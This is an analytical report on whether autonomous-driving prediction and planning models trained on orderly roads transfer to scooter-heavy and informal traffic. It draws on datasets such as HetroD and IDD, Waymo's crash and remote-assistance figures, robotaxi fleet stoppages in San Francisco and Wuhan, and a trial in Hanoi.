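Recordings of real streets avoid one weakness of simulators, because no designer has to decide when a rider will yield. Researchers use them mainly to test prediction and planning. In a prediction test, the software sees the first few seconds of a recording and forecasts where each road user will go, and researchers compare the forecast with what happened. In a planning test, the software drives one of the recorded cars. The test is closed-loop because the software's choices move that car, but it is usually non-reactive, meaning that other road users do not respond to the car, as in the merging test that Liu and colleagues ran on motorway recordings.

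### Mostly orderly roads

*MotoVerse* (Paturkar, Gangisetty and Jawahar, 2026) lists 11 earlier collections of driving data from structured traffic and four from unstructured traffic. Only two of those four include the paths of surrounding road users, which are necessary for testing predictions. Companies such as Waymo recorded many of the best-known collections with their own test cars in cities where they were already working, most of them American.

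Indian researchers have built several driving datasets. *IDD* (Varma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2018) introduced the India Driving Dataset, which contained 10,004 photographs from 182 drives in and around Bangalore and Hyderabad. Annotators outlined everything in each picture and sorted it into 34 categories, including auto-rickshaws, animals and the muddy strips beside a road. The dataset has since grown to more than 46,000 images and 12,000 lidar scans, according to Deccan Chronicle's *IIIT-H Expands Indian Driving Dataset For Research On India’s Chaotic Roads*. Researchers can use such images to test whether software recognises a rider, but not whether it can predict where the rider will go.

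In *METEOR*, Chandra, Wang and colleagues (2021) published 1,250 one-minute dashcam clips from the Hyderabad area, with labels for 16 kinds of road user and for behaviour such as cutting in, running a red light or driving on the wrong side. Four of the object detectors they tried scored between 8 and 16 out of 100 on METEOR and between 57 and 65 on Waymo's recordings. A fifth had the highest score on METEOR, 32.6, but the lowest on Waymo, 37.2. This is odd, and the Waymo scores may not all use the same measure. Chandra and colleagues examined the fifth detector in more detail, so its scores are probably the safer comparison. Those scores suggest a fairly small gap in detection between the two datasets. METEOR is poorly suited to testing a planner because it has no detailed maps and doesn't give other vehicles' positions on the ground.

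TiHAN, a research hub at the Indian Institute of Technology Hyderabad, records with a better-equipped car. TiHAN's *Open Source Datasets* lists six cameras, six radars, a lidar and satellite positioning accurate to 1 cm. It also describes a set of labelled camera images from 3,000 km of Indian roads. In January 2025 the hub sent a car on a 40-day, 4,000 km drive from Hyderabad to Jammu and back, according to Shaastra's *Eyes off the road* (2025).

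### Predicting scooters in Taiwan

The most useful test of prediction and planning in mixed traffic is *HetroD* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 17.5 hours of drone footage from Taiwan released in February 2026. It covers three junctions with traffic lights, two without and one straight road, all filmed from at least 100 m up. From that height, the footage shows scooters that a bus would hide from a car. About 70% of its 65,400 tracks belong to vulnerable road users, compared with 11.5% in Waymo's public recordings.

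Scooters outnumber cars and other larger vehicles at the HetroD sites. Riders weave, squeeze between cars and make hook turns, in which a rider turning left first crosses straight ahead, then waits at the corner and sets off with the traffic from the side street. Hook turns are fairly orderly, and half the sites have traffic lights, so HetroD is probably an easier test than Hanoi would be.

Chen and colleagues tested two well-known prediction models, MTR and Wayformer, using a shared set of tools and settings from Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024), in *UniTraj*. Under those settings a model sees two seconds of movement and forecasts the next six. It gives six possible paths for each road user, with a probability for each. The score, Brier-FDE (short for Brier final displacement error), uses only the path that ends closest to the truth:

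Brier-FDE = d + (1 − p)²

Here d is the distance in metres between the end of that path and the road user's real position, and p is the probability the model assigned to the path. If the closest path ends 1.2 m away and the model gave it a probability of 0.3, the score is 1.2 + 0.49 = 1.69. Lower scores are better. The second term is never more than 1, so an average score of 6.71 means the closest of the six predicted paths ended at least 5.7 m from the real position on average, more than the length of a car.

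| MTR's average Brier-FDE (Chen and colleagues) | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Waymo | Tested on SinD | Tested on HetroD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on nuScenes (cars, Boston and Singapore) | 2.95 | 10.43 | 5.14 | 6.76 |
| Trained on Waymo (cars, US) | 4.01 | 2.28 | 4.26 | 6.71 |
| Trained on SinD (drone, China) | 16.07 | 26.34 | 2.06 | 3.30 |
| Trained on HetroD (drone, Taiwan) | 21.39 | 26.49 | 3.71 | 0.44 |

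On HetroD, the model trained on Waymo data scored 6.71 and the model trained on HetroD scored 0.44. But Chen and colleagues tested the second model at the same six places where it had been trained. At places outside its training data, its score rose to 1.17. When they trained it on the morning rush and tested it on late-morning traffic at the same places, it scored 0.42. The model had evidently learned the usual paths through particular junctions. MTR is prone to this because it starts from a list of typical endpoints taken from its training data. A developer expanding into a new district should therefore expect a score closer to 1.17.

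A score of 1.17 is still much better than 6.71, though it may overstate the model's accuracy. A planner has to allow for several of the six paths because it can't identify the best one in advance. A six-second score is also a poor guide to errors over the next second, which matter most at walking pace.

Two-wheelers were the hardest to predict. Chen and colleagues measured this on a filtered set of test cases, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the 0.44. The HetroD-trained model averaged about 0.95 on the filtered set.

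| Average Brier-FDE on filtered HetroD cases (Chen and colleagues) | MTR trained on Waymo | MTR trained on HetroD |
|---|---|---|
| Two-wheelers | 8.69 | 1.16 |
| Cars and other larger vehicles | 3.64 | 0.83 |
| Pedestrians | 2.85 | 0.26 |
| Less crowded and mixed scenes | 5.01 | 0.90 |
| More crowded and mixed scenes | 8.04 | 1.06 |

Predictions for pedestrians score well largely because pedestrians don't move far in six seconds. Crowding raised the Waymo-trained model's error by 60% but the HetroD-trained model's by only 18%. Much of the difficulty therefore came from a lack of suitable training data, and dense, mixed traffic is not inherently unpredictable, at least at this level of disorder.

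### Traffic or camera angle

Waymo's recordings differ from HetroD in how complete the tracks are, as well as in how disorderly the traffic is. The sensors on Waymo's cars can't detect road users who pass behind other vehicles, so many of its tracks have gaps, whereas HetroD's drone tracks are nearly complete. A model trained on one kind of track may do badly on the other even if people drive the same way in both datasets.

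Chen and colleagues tried to narrow down the cause by giving the foreign-trained models the list of typical endpoints for the test location. A large gap remained, which they attribute to the camera's viewpoint. The model trained on SinD, which is also drone footage, did better on HetroD than the Waymo-trained model, with a score of 3.30. But 62% of the road users in SinD are vulnerable ones, so its traffic is also more like Taiwan's, and this comparison can't separate the effect of viewpoint from that of traffic mix. A model trained on existing drone footage of German junctions would make a better comparison, because that footage shares HetroD's viewpoint but not its dense scooter traffic.

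Models can also fail badly when moved from one orderly place to another. MTR trained on nuScenes scored worse on Waymo's recordings, at 10.43, than it did in Taiwan. A poor score in a new place is therefore not by itself a sign of chaotic traffic. The result also doesn't mean that American traffic is harder to predict, because errors in metres tend to grow with speed. Feng and colleagues found a smaller gap when they compared cities within a single collection. A model trained in Pittsburgh scored 2.4 there and 3.5 in Singapore, while one trained in Singapore scored 2.1 at home and 4.9 in Pittsburgh.

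The 6.71 is also the score of a small academic model, MTR, which has about 60 million parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) and was trained on 30% of one public collection. Companies train far larger models on far more driving than they publish, so their software could do much better in Taiwan without any local data. But size alone doesn't guarantee good results. Paturkar and colleagues tested a driving model with 10 billion parameters on video from Indian motorbikes, without any local training. They asked it to name the rider's manoeuvre from seven options, and it mostly chose "U-turn". Even after seeing the whole manoeuvre, it was right 11% of the time, whereas always answering "left turn" would have been right 31% of the time.

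### Planning among riders who cannot react

Chen and colleagues also had two rule-based planners drive cars in 4,420 scenarios from HetroD. One was the Intelligent Driver Model, which responds only to the vehicle directly ahead. The other, PDM-Closed, simulates several ways of following the lane and picks the best. It performs strongly on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recordings in the United States and Singapore.

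| Results (Chen and colleagues) | Intelligent Driver Model, nuPlan | Intelligent Driver Model, HetroD | PDM-Closed, nuPlan | PDM-Closed, HetroD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At-fault collision rate | 0.016 | 0.074 | 0.006 | 0.040 |
| Sideways contacts with vulnerable road users | not given | 0.031 | not given | 0.022 |
| Frontal contacts with vulnerable road users | not given | 0.008 | not given | 0.004 |
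| Progress ratio (higher is better) | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

On HetroD, PDM-Closed caused a collision in about one scenario in 25, and more than half of those collisions were sideways contacts with vulnerable road users. The planners probably had trouble with how close the Taiwanese riders came and from which side. The number of vulnerable road users can't be the whole explanation, because by Chen and colleagues' count they make up 46% of road users in nuPlan as well.

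This is to be expected of software that follows a lane. In narrow streets the planners kept to the centre line on the map even when that took the car off the road. They did this so often that Chen and colleagues switched off the penalty for leaving the road, so that it would not hide the collisions. The overall score still fell from 0.85 to 0.68 for the Intelligent Driver Model and from 0.83 to 0.70 for PDM-Closed, and would have fallen further with the penalty on.

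Replayed riders can't react to the car, so the collision rates don't estimate how often a real car would crash. For example, a scooter may have come through a space that the original driver made by moving over half a metre. If the planner keeps the car in the middle of the lane, the replayed scooter hits its side, although a real rider would probably have braked or gone round. Replay can also make a planner look better than it is. When a planner leaves a larger gap than the original driver did, no replayed rider moves into it and holds the car up, as a real rider might.

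The comparison with nuPlan probably also exaggerates the difference between the two places. Chen and colleagues picked road users with long journeys, abrupt changes of direction or many close interactions, so the HetroD scenarios are harder than average for those streets. Their results are good evidence that lane-following rules work badly when riders are alongside. But they tested no planner that had learned from data, so the results provide little evidence about the learned planners that many developers now use.

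### Whether mastering chaos means mastering everything

Training on Taiwan's scooter-heavy traffic did not prepare a model to predict traffic elsewhere. The HetroD-trained model scored 21.39 on nuScenes and 26.49 on Waymo's recordings, far worse than the Waymo-trained model did in Taiwan. This is probably because it was trained mostly on slow traffic at a few junctions, whereas a car at 50 km/h covers 83 m in six seconds. The change from drone to car recordings probably added to the error. Taiwan's disorder is unlikely to be the main cause, because a model trained on SinD, which was filmed by drone at Chinese junctions with traffic lights, did almost as badly on Waymo's data, at 26.34.

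Recognising objects is a partial exception. Varma and colleagues trained two copies of the same image-labelling model, one on images of Indian streets and the other on Cityscapes, a collection of images from orderly European streets. They scored each model from 0 to 100 by how well the areas it marked overlapped with the correct ones. The Indian-trained model scored 70 on Indian streets and 49 on European ones, while the European-trained model scored 76 on European streets and 34 on Indian ones. Disorderly streets contain a wider range of objects, which seems to make them better training for recognising objects. Even so, the Indian-trained model did much worse on European streets than the European-trained model.

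A developer can train one model on both kinds of data. When Feng and colleagues trained MTR on nuScenes, Waymo and a third dataset together, the combined model did at least as well on each dataset as a model trained on that dataset alone. On nuScenes, the smallest of the three, the score improved from 2.86 to 2.27. All three datasets came from fairly orderly roads, but the result suggests that adding Taiwanese or Indian recordings needn't make a large enough model worse in Phoenix.

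### How much local data closes the gap

The HetroD experiment compares a model with no local training to one with only local training. Developers would normally train a model on all the data they have, then tune it on recordings from the new place. *COTTA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach in South Korea with a prediction model called QCNet. The score is the distance in metres between the best predicted endpoint and the true one after four seconds, without the penalty for low confidence.

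| Training (Park and colleagues) | Endpoint error in Korea |
|---|---|
| US data only | 1.46 m |
| Korean data only | 2.72 m |
| US data, then the whole model tuned on Korean data | 0.72 m |
| US data, then only the part that produces the forecasts tuned on Korean data | 0.44 m |

The best method cut the American model's error by 70% without changing the part that interprets the scene, so that part of the American training carried over well. The Korean-only model's result is a little suspicious, because its average error along the path was smaller than the untuned American model's but its error at the end was almost twice as large. Park and colleagues attribute this to too little data. They tested only vehicles, using recordings from two cars that drove fixed routes. If the test and training recordings came from the same roads, the tuned models may have learned those roads, as MTR did in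 Taiwan. Nobody in these studies tuned an American model on HetroD, which would more directly test what a company could achieve among scooters.

A map can sometimes replace recordings of local drivers. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) moved a driving policy from Boston to Singapore, where people drive on the left. The unchanged policy reached its goal in 42% of nine-second simulated scenarios. A policy trained only to imitate drivers in 3,200 Singapore scenarios, or eight hours of traffic, succeeded in 55%. Self-play on the Singapore map raised the Boston policy's success rate to between 87% and 94%.

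Most of that improvement came from keeping the car on the road rather than from handling other drivers better. The share of runs in which the car left the road fell from 36% to about 1%, while the share with a collision fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. The Boston policy's errors came mainly from the shape of the roads and the side to drive on. In the main test, the other moving cars were also copies of the policy, so it did not have to deal with Singaporean drivers. Wang and colleagues say that a map alone captures local driving culture poorly. This is a bigger problem in Chennai, where riders ignore the lanes on the map.

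Other recent studies suggest that decisions about manoeuvres and speed transfer worst to new countries. In *ScenePilot-4K* (2026), researchers trained a model on Chinese driving and tested it in Europe, the United States, Japan and South Korea. It still described scenes well, but its planning got much worse, especially when it had to choose a manoeuvre. *Less is More* (2025) describes a model trained in Boston and Singapore and tested in Delft and Oxford, where it could predict a plausible path but get the speed wrong. Negotiating a crowded junction consists mostly of choosing when to go and how fast, so these failures matter more in informal traffic than their effect on an average score implies.

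Paturkar and colleagues provide the most direct evidence from India. They tuned two models of the same design, each with about 2 billion parameters, on 566 short clips filmed from motorbikes. Only one of the models had already trained on driving. Tuning raised the general model's accuracy at naming a manoeuvre halfway through it from 30% to 68%, and the driving model's from 34% to 76%. Earlier training on driving therefore added about eight percentage points after tuning, much less than the local clips added.

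Tuning was less effective for predicting where surrounding vehicles would be 1.5 seconds later. The driving model's average error over that period fell from 95 to 60 pixels, but a much simpler specialised model trained on the same clips had an error of 52. On this task, the model with earlier training on driving did no better than the one without it. The camera was on a leaning, shaking motorbike, which makes prediction harder than it would be from a car, and neither model had to drive. Still, a few hundred local clips improved one skill greatly and the other moderately. Wang and colleagues cite similar experience at Wayve, whose large models transferred to new cities that resembled their training data but needed local recordings where traffic was distinctly different.

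## Robotaxi fleets in busy, rule-bound cities

People who share their streets with a robotaxi fleet can learn that its cars will always give way, which replayed riders can't. Waymo has the largest fleet in the United States. In February 2026 it had 3,000 cars, which drove more than 4 million miles (6.4 million km) and gave over 400,000 rides a week (Waymo, 2026). By November it operated in 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). San Francisco is the most useful of these for judging dense traffic, although most people there still follow the written rules.

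### From polite to assertive

For years, Waymo's cars in San Francisco were known for their caution. If one reached a stop sign at the same time as another driver, it would let the other driver go first, according to *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025). One regular passenger, Jennifer Jeffries, avoided taking Waymos downtown. She had once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture from it.

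By the autumn of 2025, the cars had begun crossing double yellow lines to get round stopped delivery trucks. Two changed lanes in a tunnel where the driver behind had never seen anyone do so. Another set off from a four-way stop alongside the car in the next lane instead of waiting its turn. Jeffries now finds them at least as good as an Uber driver downtown, though they sometimes pass closer to other cars than a person would.

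Waymo made this change deliberately. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", and that this was necessary for expanding in such a busy city. He said that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. He defended crossing the double line by saying that road rules can conflict, since drivers are also supposed to avoid obstructing traffic. His explanation fits the theory that a car known to yield will lose time, but he didn't say that other drivers had learned to exploit the cars.

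Some residents preferred the way the cars used to drive. A Waymo began to accelerate as soon as Marc Schreiber had walked past its front, while he was still on the crossing. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They couldn't ticket it because California law did not yet allow them to cite a car without a driver.

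The cars' failures around school buses were more serious. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an evaluation after a Waymo passed a school bus in Atlanta, according to School Transportation News. Waymo recalled its software on 10 December, but *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, by the safety specialist Philip Koopman (2026), describes another violation on 12 January. Waymo explained in the recall notice that a car that had yielded to a bus might set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing. There is no public evidence that making the cars more assertive caused these violations, though setting off too soon is a natural risk of doing so.

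In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways after a car failed to recognise a police blockade, according to *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* (Barmann, 2026). Waymo then paused freeway driving across the country. The car's failure had little to do with assertiveness in crowded streets.

If caution had made the cars safe, crashes should have become more frequent after the change. Waymo's totals show no sign of this. In December 2025, after about 100 million miles, the company reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. By the end of June 2026, the figure was 95%, and more than half the miles used to calculate it were not in the earlier figure. But serious crashes are rare, and the fleet was also expanding, so these totals can't show whether more cautious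 cars would have had even fewer.

### The crash record

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. Companies must report even minor crashes involving automated cars to NHTSA. To estimate the crash rate for human drivers, researchers divide the number of police-reported passenger vehicle crashes in the same areas by the distance those vehicles drove, excluding freeways. They then give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. The Waymo and human crash rates both include crashes regardless of fault.

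| Injury crashes per million miles (Waymo) | Waymo cars | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta area | 0.81 | 6.44 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| All five | 0.67 | 3.77 |

The human figures are adjusted upward because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without this adjustment, the overall human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

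Human drivers have 3.4 times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, but Waymo's cars have only 1.2 times as many. Waymo's cars therefore still avoid injuries well in a busier city, at least one where people mostly follow the rules. But an independent study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found a larger difference between the cities. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to police, but the reduction was 76% in Phoenix and only 35% in San Francisco, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar*, which adds that inconsistent standards for what counts as reportable may explain the gap.

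Waymo's advantage over human drivers is smaller in rear-end crashes than in crashes at junctions, which matters for dense traffic. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with vehicles crossing or turning at junctions, and Waymo had 15. Waymo had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 for human drivers, and these make up almost half of all its injury crashes. IIHS found that Waymos ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, so in most of the 88 another vehicle probably hit the Waymo from behind. This could be a bigger problem in Chennai, where riders follow closely.

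The record also includes little driving among swarms of motorbikes. Motorcycle crashes make up only about 4% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers in these cities. Waymo had 8 such crashes where human drivers would have had 43, but nearly all of its miles were probably in traffic dominated by cars.

These rates don't measure progress through a jam. A car that waits 20 minutes at a junction adds no distance and no injuries during the wait, so its record is the same as if it had crossed at once. Contact at walking pace also rarely injures anyone inside a vehicle. In 41% of the crashes Waymo reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph (1.6 km/h). Injury figures leave out most of these scrapes, which are the most likely kind of collision in a packed street.

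### Halting in front of other people

Video provides better evidence of how cars negotiate. *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (University of Copenhagen, 2023) describes a study by Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen of 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos of self-driving cars. In one video, a family of four stands at the kerb of a residential street. The car slows and the parents wave it on, but it stops beside them for 11 seconds. When they start to cross, the car moves off and they jump back onto the pavement.

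The researchers use the term "halting problem" for cases where people nearby can't tell whether a stopped car is yielding or has stopped for some other reason. *Walking with Robots* (2026) describes a resulting standoff in which a self-driving car appears to wait for another driver, then starts to move just as that driver does, leaving both momentarily stuck. Brown wrote in The Conversation that, in the recordings, the cars most often responded to unusual situations by simply halting on the road.

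Enthusiasts uploaded the videos and probably chose the interesting moments, so the study can't show how often cars halt. The footage also predates Waymo's change in driving style. However, the study does identify a condition for creeping to work. People can make room for a car that edges forward only if they can tell it is about to proceed, which is hard when it starts and stops erratically.

Cars still got stuck after the change. In December 2025, two empty Waymos touched while one was turning round in a congested dead-end street in San Francisco, and they blocked a third. Waymo confirmed that staff had to drive them away, according to California Insider's *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a driver who waited 50 minutes behind two Waymos at a junction and eventually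 called the police.

Even a short delay to an ambulance can be dangerous. In March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance responding to a shooting in Austin. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Still Has A Problem Stopping For School Buses* (2026) calls the criticism a little overblown, because the car moved after a few moments and another ambulance was already nearby. Such incidents show that the problem persists, but judging whether it is getting rarer would also require a count of uneventful trips.

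### Help from a distance

When a robotaxi can't proceed or its software can't determine how to, it can request remote assistance. A worker elsewhere looks at the car's data and answers a question or suggests what to do, but the car's software usually does the driving. Tesla is an exception, since its remote workers can drive a car at up to 10 mph (16 km/h), according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. In 2026, the senator's staff asked seven American companies how often their cars needed help, and all refused to say.

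Waymo's staffing figures set an upper limit on how often its cars could have requested remote help. In February 2026, about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any time, or one for every 43 cars. Over a week they worked about 11,800 hours, which comes to 11 seconds for each mile the fleet drove, or 1.8 minutes per ride. If each request took 30 seconds to handle, the cars could have made at most one every 2.8 miles (4.5 km) on average. The true rate must have been well below this, because agents need spare time to answer promptly.

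A car in informal traffic could easily need more help than this. Suppose it averaged 2 m/s and needed 30 seconds of help at every junction, with junctions 300 m apart. Each agent could then look after only five cars, and a fleet of 3,000 would need 600 agents on duty.

Remote agents also respond too slowly to choose gaps in traffic. For Waymo's overseas agents, who make up half its remote workforce, information takes an average of 0.25 seconds to travel each way. If an agent decides in one second, the car receives the answer 1.5 seconds after sending the information. By then, a motorbike at the average Chennai speed has moved almost 4 m. An agent can confirm that a traffic light is broken or suggest a way round an obstacle, but the car has to negotiate with riders by itself.

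Remote agents can also give wrong advice. The companies told Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous suggestions, but federal investigators found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

### When many cars ask at once

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

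According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's public utilities regulator, the first signals failed at around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level, and some cars waited at junctions for answers. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed most of the service the next day.

A small excess of requests can cause long waits. Suppose 70 agents each handle one request a minute, but 80 arrive. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait more than four minutes. Waiting cars also block those behind them. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that images of the blackout show some robotaxis blocking others. A car at the back of such a queue can't move until the one at the front does, so he suggests that companies may need to treat the cars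 as a system when deciding which to help first.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo says some of these stops had other causes, including ordinary congestion, and that it can't always tell whether the car really needed help. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this appears to confuse stops with cars.

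SFCTA reports that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. At least three Waymos hindered emergency services. One or more of them delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that caused the blackout. At a city hearing in March 2026, officials complained that Waymo had once taken almost an hour to respond.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests for help and a way to tell cars that an area has lost power, so that they ask for less help. Like its earlier change to how the cars drive, this makes them decide more for themselves to avoid holding up traffic.

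Chinese robotaxis failed in a different way. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, stopped on the roads of Wuhan, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. and later said nobody was hurt, according to Caixin Global (2026). Some cars stopped on elevated roads, where passengers were trapped for up to two hours, Gioino (2026) reports in Fortune. Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026) reports that videos showed other vehicles running into the back of some of the stopped cars. The authorities then stopped companies from adding new cars to their fleets, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026).

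| Fleet stoppage | Cause | Cars involved | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 20 December 2025 | Power cut and a backlog of requests for help | 829 in the area, with 1,593 stops | At least 2 minutes per stop; rides suspended until the next day |
| Wuhan, 31 March 2026 | "System failure", not explained further | At least 100 | Up to 2 hours for passengers |
| San Francisco, 18 November 2026 | Flooded streets | Several | Service paused from about 11 a.m. until after 3 p.m. |

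During the flood, one Waymo blocked a junction and another broke down at a different junction, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the stuck cars caused traffic jams. Waymo had already reduced its fleet because it expected the storm.

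These three stoppages show what happens when a fleet needs more help than it has. They are poor evidence that robotaxis can't negotiate, because crowded streets did not cause any of them. But an unfamiliar kind of traffic could create the same shortage of help every rush hour, and the consequences would be worse in a packed street, where a stopped car has no space to pull into. According to Smith, a car that pauses in a live lane, in a way a human driver would not, should arguably count as Level 3 rather than Level 4. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) also questions whether stopping is always a safe last resort.

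### Chinese passengers' complaints

Several passengers in China interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) described some of the same excessive caution that Waymo tried to remove from its cars. One said that a robotaxi "doesn't dare to compete for lanes", so other drivers cut in front of it. Another complained that it kept braking hard when this happened. A car would brake this way if it restored its full following distance after every cut-in, though passengers can't see which rule the software is applying. One interviewee remembered a robotaxi that stayed in one place for more than 30 minutes.

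Interviews can't show how common these problems are, and at least one passenger thought the cars sometimes bent traffic rules slightly. The complaints about cutting in concern other vehicles generally, but Chinese cities also have many e-bikes, and a cautious robotaxi could lose even more time among them. The fleets there must have extensive experience of this, but the companies have not published figures on how well their cars handle it.

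### Tests in London, Tokyo and New York

London is a useful test because pedestrians may legally cross almost anywhere. In *Self-driving taxis hit London* (Chan, 2026), the head of the city's taxi drivers' association says it is "virtually impossible" to drive there without someone walking in front of you. In a demonstration Chan describes, one of Wayve's cars drove a three-mile (5 km) loop among traffic, cyclists and people crossing the road without problems. Its only rough moment was a firm stop at a changing traffic light. A single ride arranged by the company is weak evidence, but it went much better than the jerky run through Bangalore in 2017.

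Waymo began automated driving in London in April 2026, with trained specialists at the wheel. Despite its long record in the United States, the company collected local data first. According to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), its staff drove tens of thousands of miles manually, and the company used the data to build a simulated London for training.

In New York, Waymo's test permits expired at the end of March 2026, and people took over the driving. Streetsblog NYC's *Tuesday’s Headlines* reports that eight of the cars had received 38 speed-camera tickets by July, all while people were driving, and that the cars had not driven recklessly under automated control. This is good evidence that the software keeps to speed limits, but not that it can get past stopped delivery vans.

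Vital City's *Tokyo and London are Test-Driving Waymo. New York, Take Notes* raises this question about New York, where drivers constantly have to get around double-parked vehicles and e-bikes. It describes Waymo's cars as very rule-bound, which seems out of date because they now drive differently in San Francisco. Waymo has run limited test rides in Tokyo, but these have produced little public evidence of how its cars handle crowded streets.

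### What the companies keep private

Operators publish a lot about crashes but very little about delay. They don't publish the time lost per mile, the number of failed merges, or how requests for help vary with traffic density. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

California's regulator requires quarterly data on stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo claims confidentiality for its figures and released the blackout total as an exception. In its filing, the company lists a congested merge among the routine reasons for such stops. A breakdown of these stops by cause and traffic density would be the most direct public evidence yet of how often robotaxis fail to negotiate their way through traffic.

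Even that would miss shorter delays. A car that loses 30 seconds at each of ten junctions arrives five minutes late without ever stopping for two minutes. Researchers could measure these delays without the companies' help by repeatedly sending a robotaxi and a human-driven taxi along the same route at the same time.

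## Trials in traffic without lane discipline

Robotaxi companies have built their long records in cities where most people follow the written rules. The evidence on informal traffic comes from small trials and demonstrations, and the companies that ran them usually reported the results themselves.

### Hanoi's technology park

On 25 August 2026, the Hanoi government approved a 24-month trial by Phenikaa-X, a company spun out of the city's Phenikaa University. The trial covers robotaxis, buses, delivery robots and cleaning robots. Tuoi Tre News' *Hanoi allows 24-month trial of autonomous buses, robotaxis* (2026) sets out the conditions for the two passenger services.

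| Condition | Robotaxis | Buses |
|---|---|---|
| Route | About 11.5 km in Hoa Lac Hi-Tech Park | About 2.8 km on a nearby university campus |
| Passengers | Up to 4 | Up to 8 |
| Top speed | 40 km/h | 40 km/h |
| Hours | 9:00 to 16:30 | 9:00 to 16:30 |
| Excluded weather | Heavy rain, storms, flooding, strong wind, dense fog | Same |
| Person on board | Safety supervisor who can take control | Same |
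| Fares | None | None |

The routes are fixed, and the company has mapped them in detail. When city officials took their first ride on 10 September, the car followed a stored map and had a safety driver in the cockpit, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Hanoi vice-chairman takes first ride in self-driving car* (2026).

The park is far from Hanoi's difficult traffic. Hoa Lac High-Tech Park's *Strategic Location* (2016) puts it about 30 km from the city centre, and the Hanoi government's *Mixed use zone within Hoa Lac Hi-Tech Park* puts it about 37 km away. Hanoi Times lists "low traffic pressure" among the area's attractions for engineers. A car that regularly reaches 40 km/h there isn't in dense traffic, since cars in the Chennai jam averaged about 7 km/h. The permitted hours also exclude most commuting hours. The trial can test sensing, mapping and how people use the service, but the car will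 rarely meet a few dozen riders competing for the same piece of road.

The cars will also drive the same route repeatedly. One robotaxi averaging 20 km/h for the full 7.5 hours a day could cover more than 100,000 km in 24 months, or about 9,500 laps. In Taiwan, a prediction model scored much better at junctions it had trained on than at new ones, so a good result after thousands of laps would be weak evidence of how the cars would perform on streets they had not driven.

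Le Anh Son, who directs both the company and the university, told a panel in November 2026 that the company's software can identify up to 300 moving objects around the car in a single frame, using ordinary graphics processors (VietNamNet, *Hanoi autonomous vehicle testing unlocks global commercial potential*, 2026). At the density of the most crowded patch in Chennai, 300 vehicles would fill a circle of about 17 m radius around the car. That range is ample for a car that can stop within a metre or two. But most of the 300 would be hidden behind others, and the car can't determine from a rider's position whether that rider will yield.

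Son also said that when the university began developing self-driving vehicles, it tried imported software in Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City. He said the software didn't work because it was written for clearly marked lanes and orderly cars. This is plausible, since lane-following planners also did badly among Taiwan's scooters. But Son named no product and gave no figures. The tests probably date from 2021 or earlier, since Phenikaa-X had been developing its own system for more than five years by September 2026, so they are weak evidence about the large learned models that companies use now.

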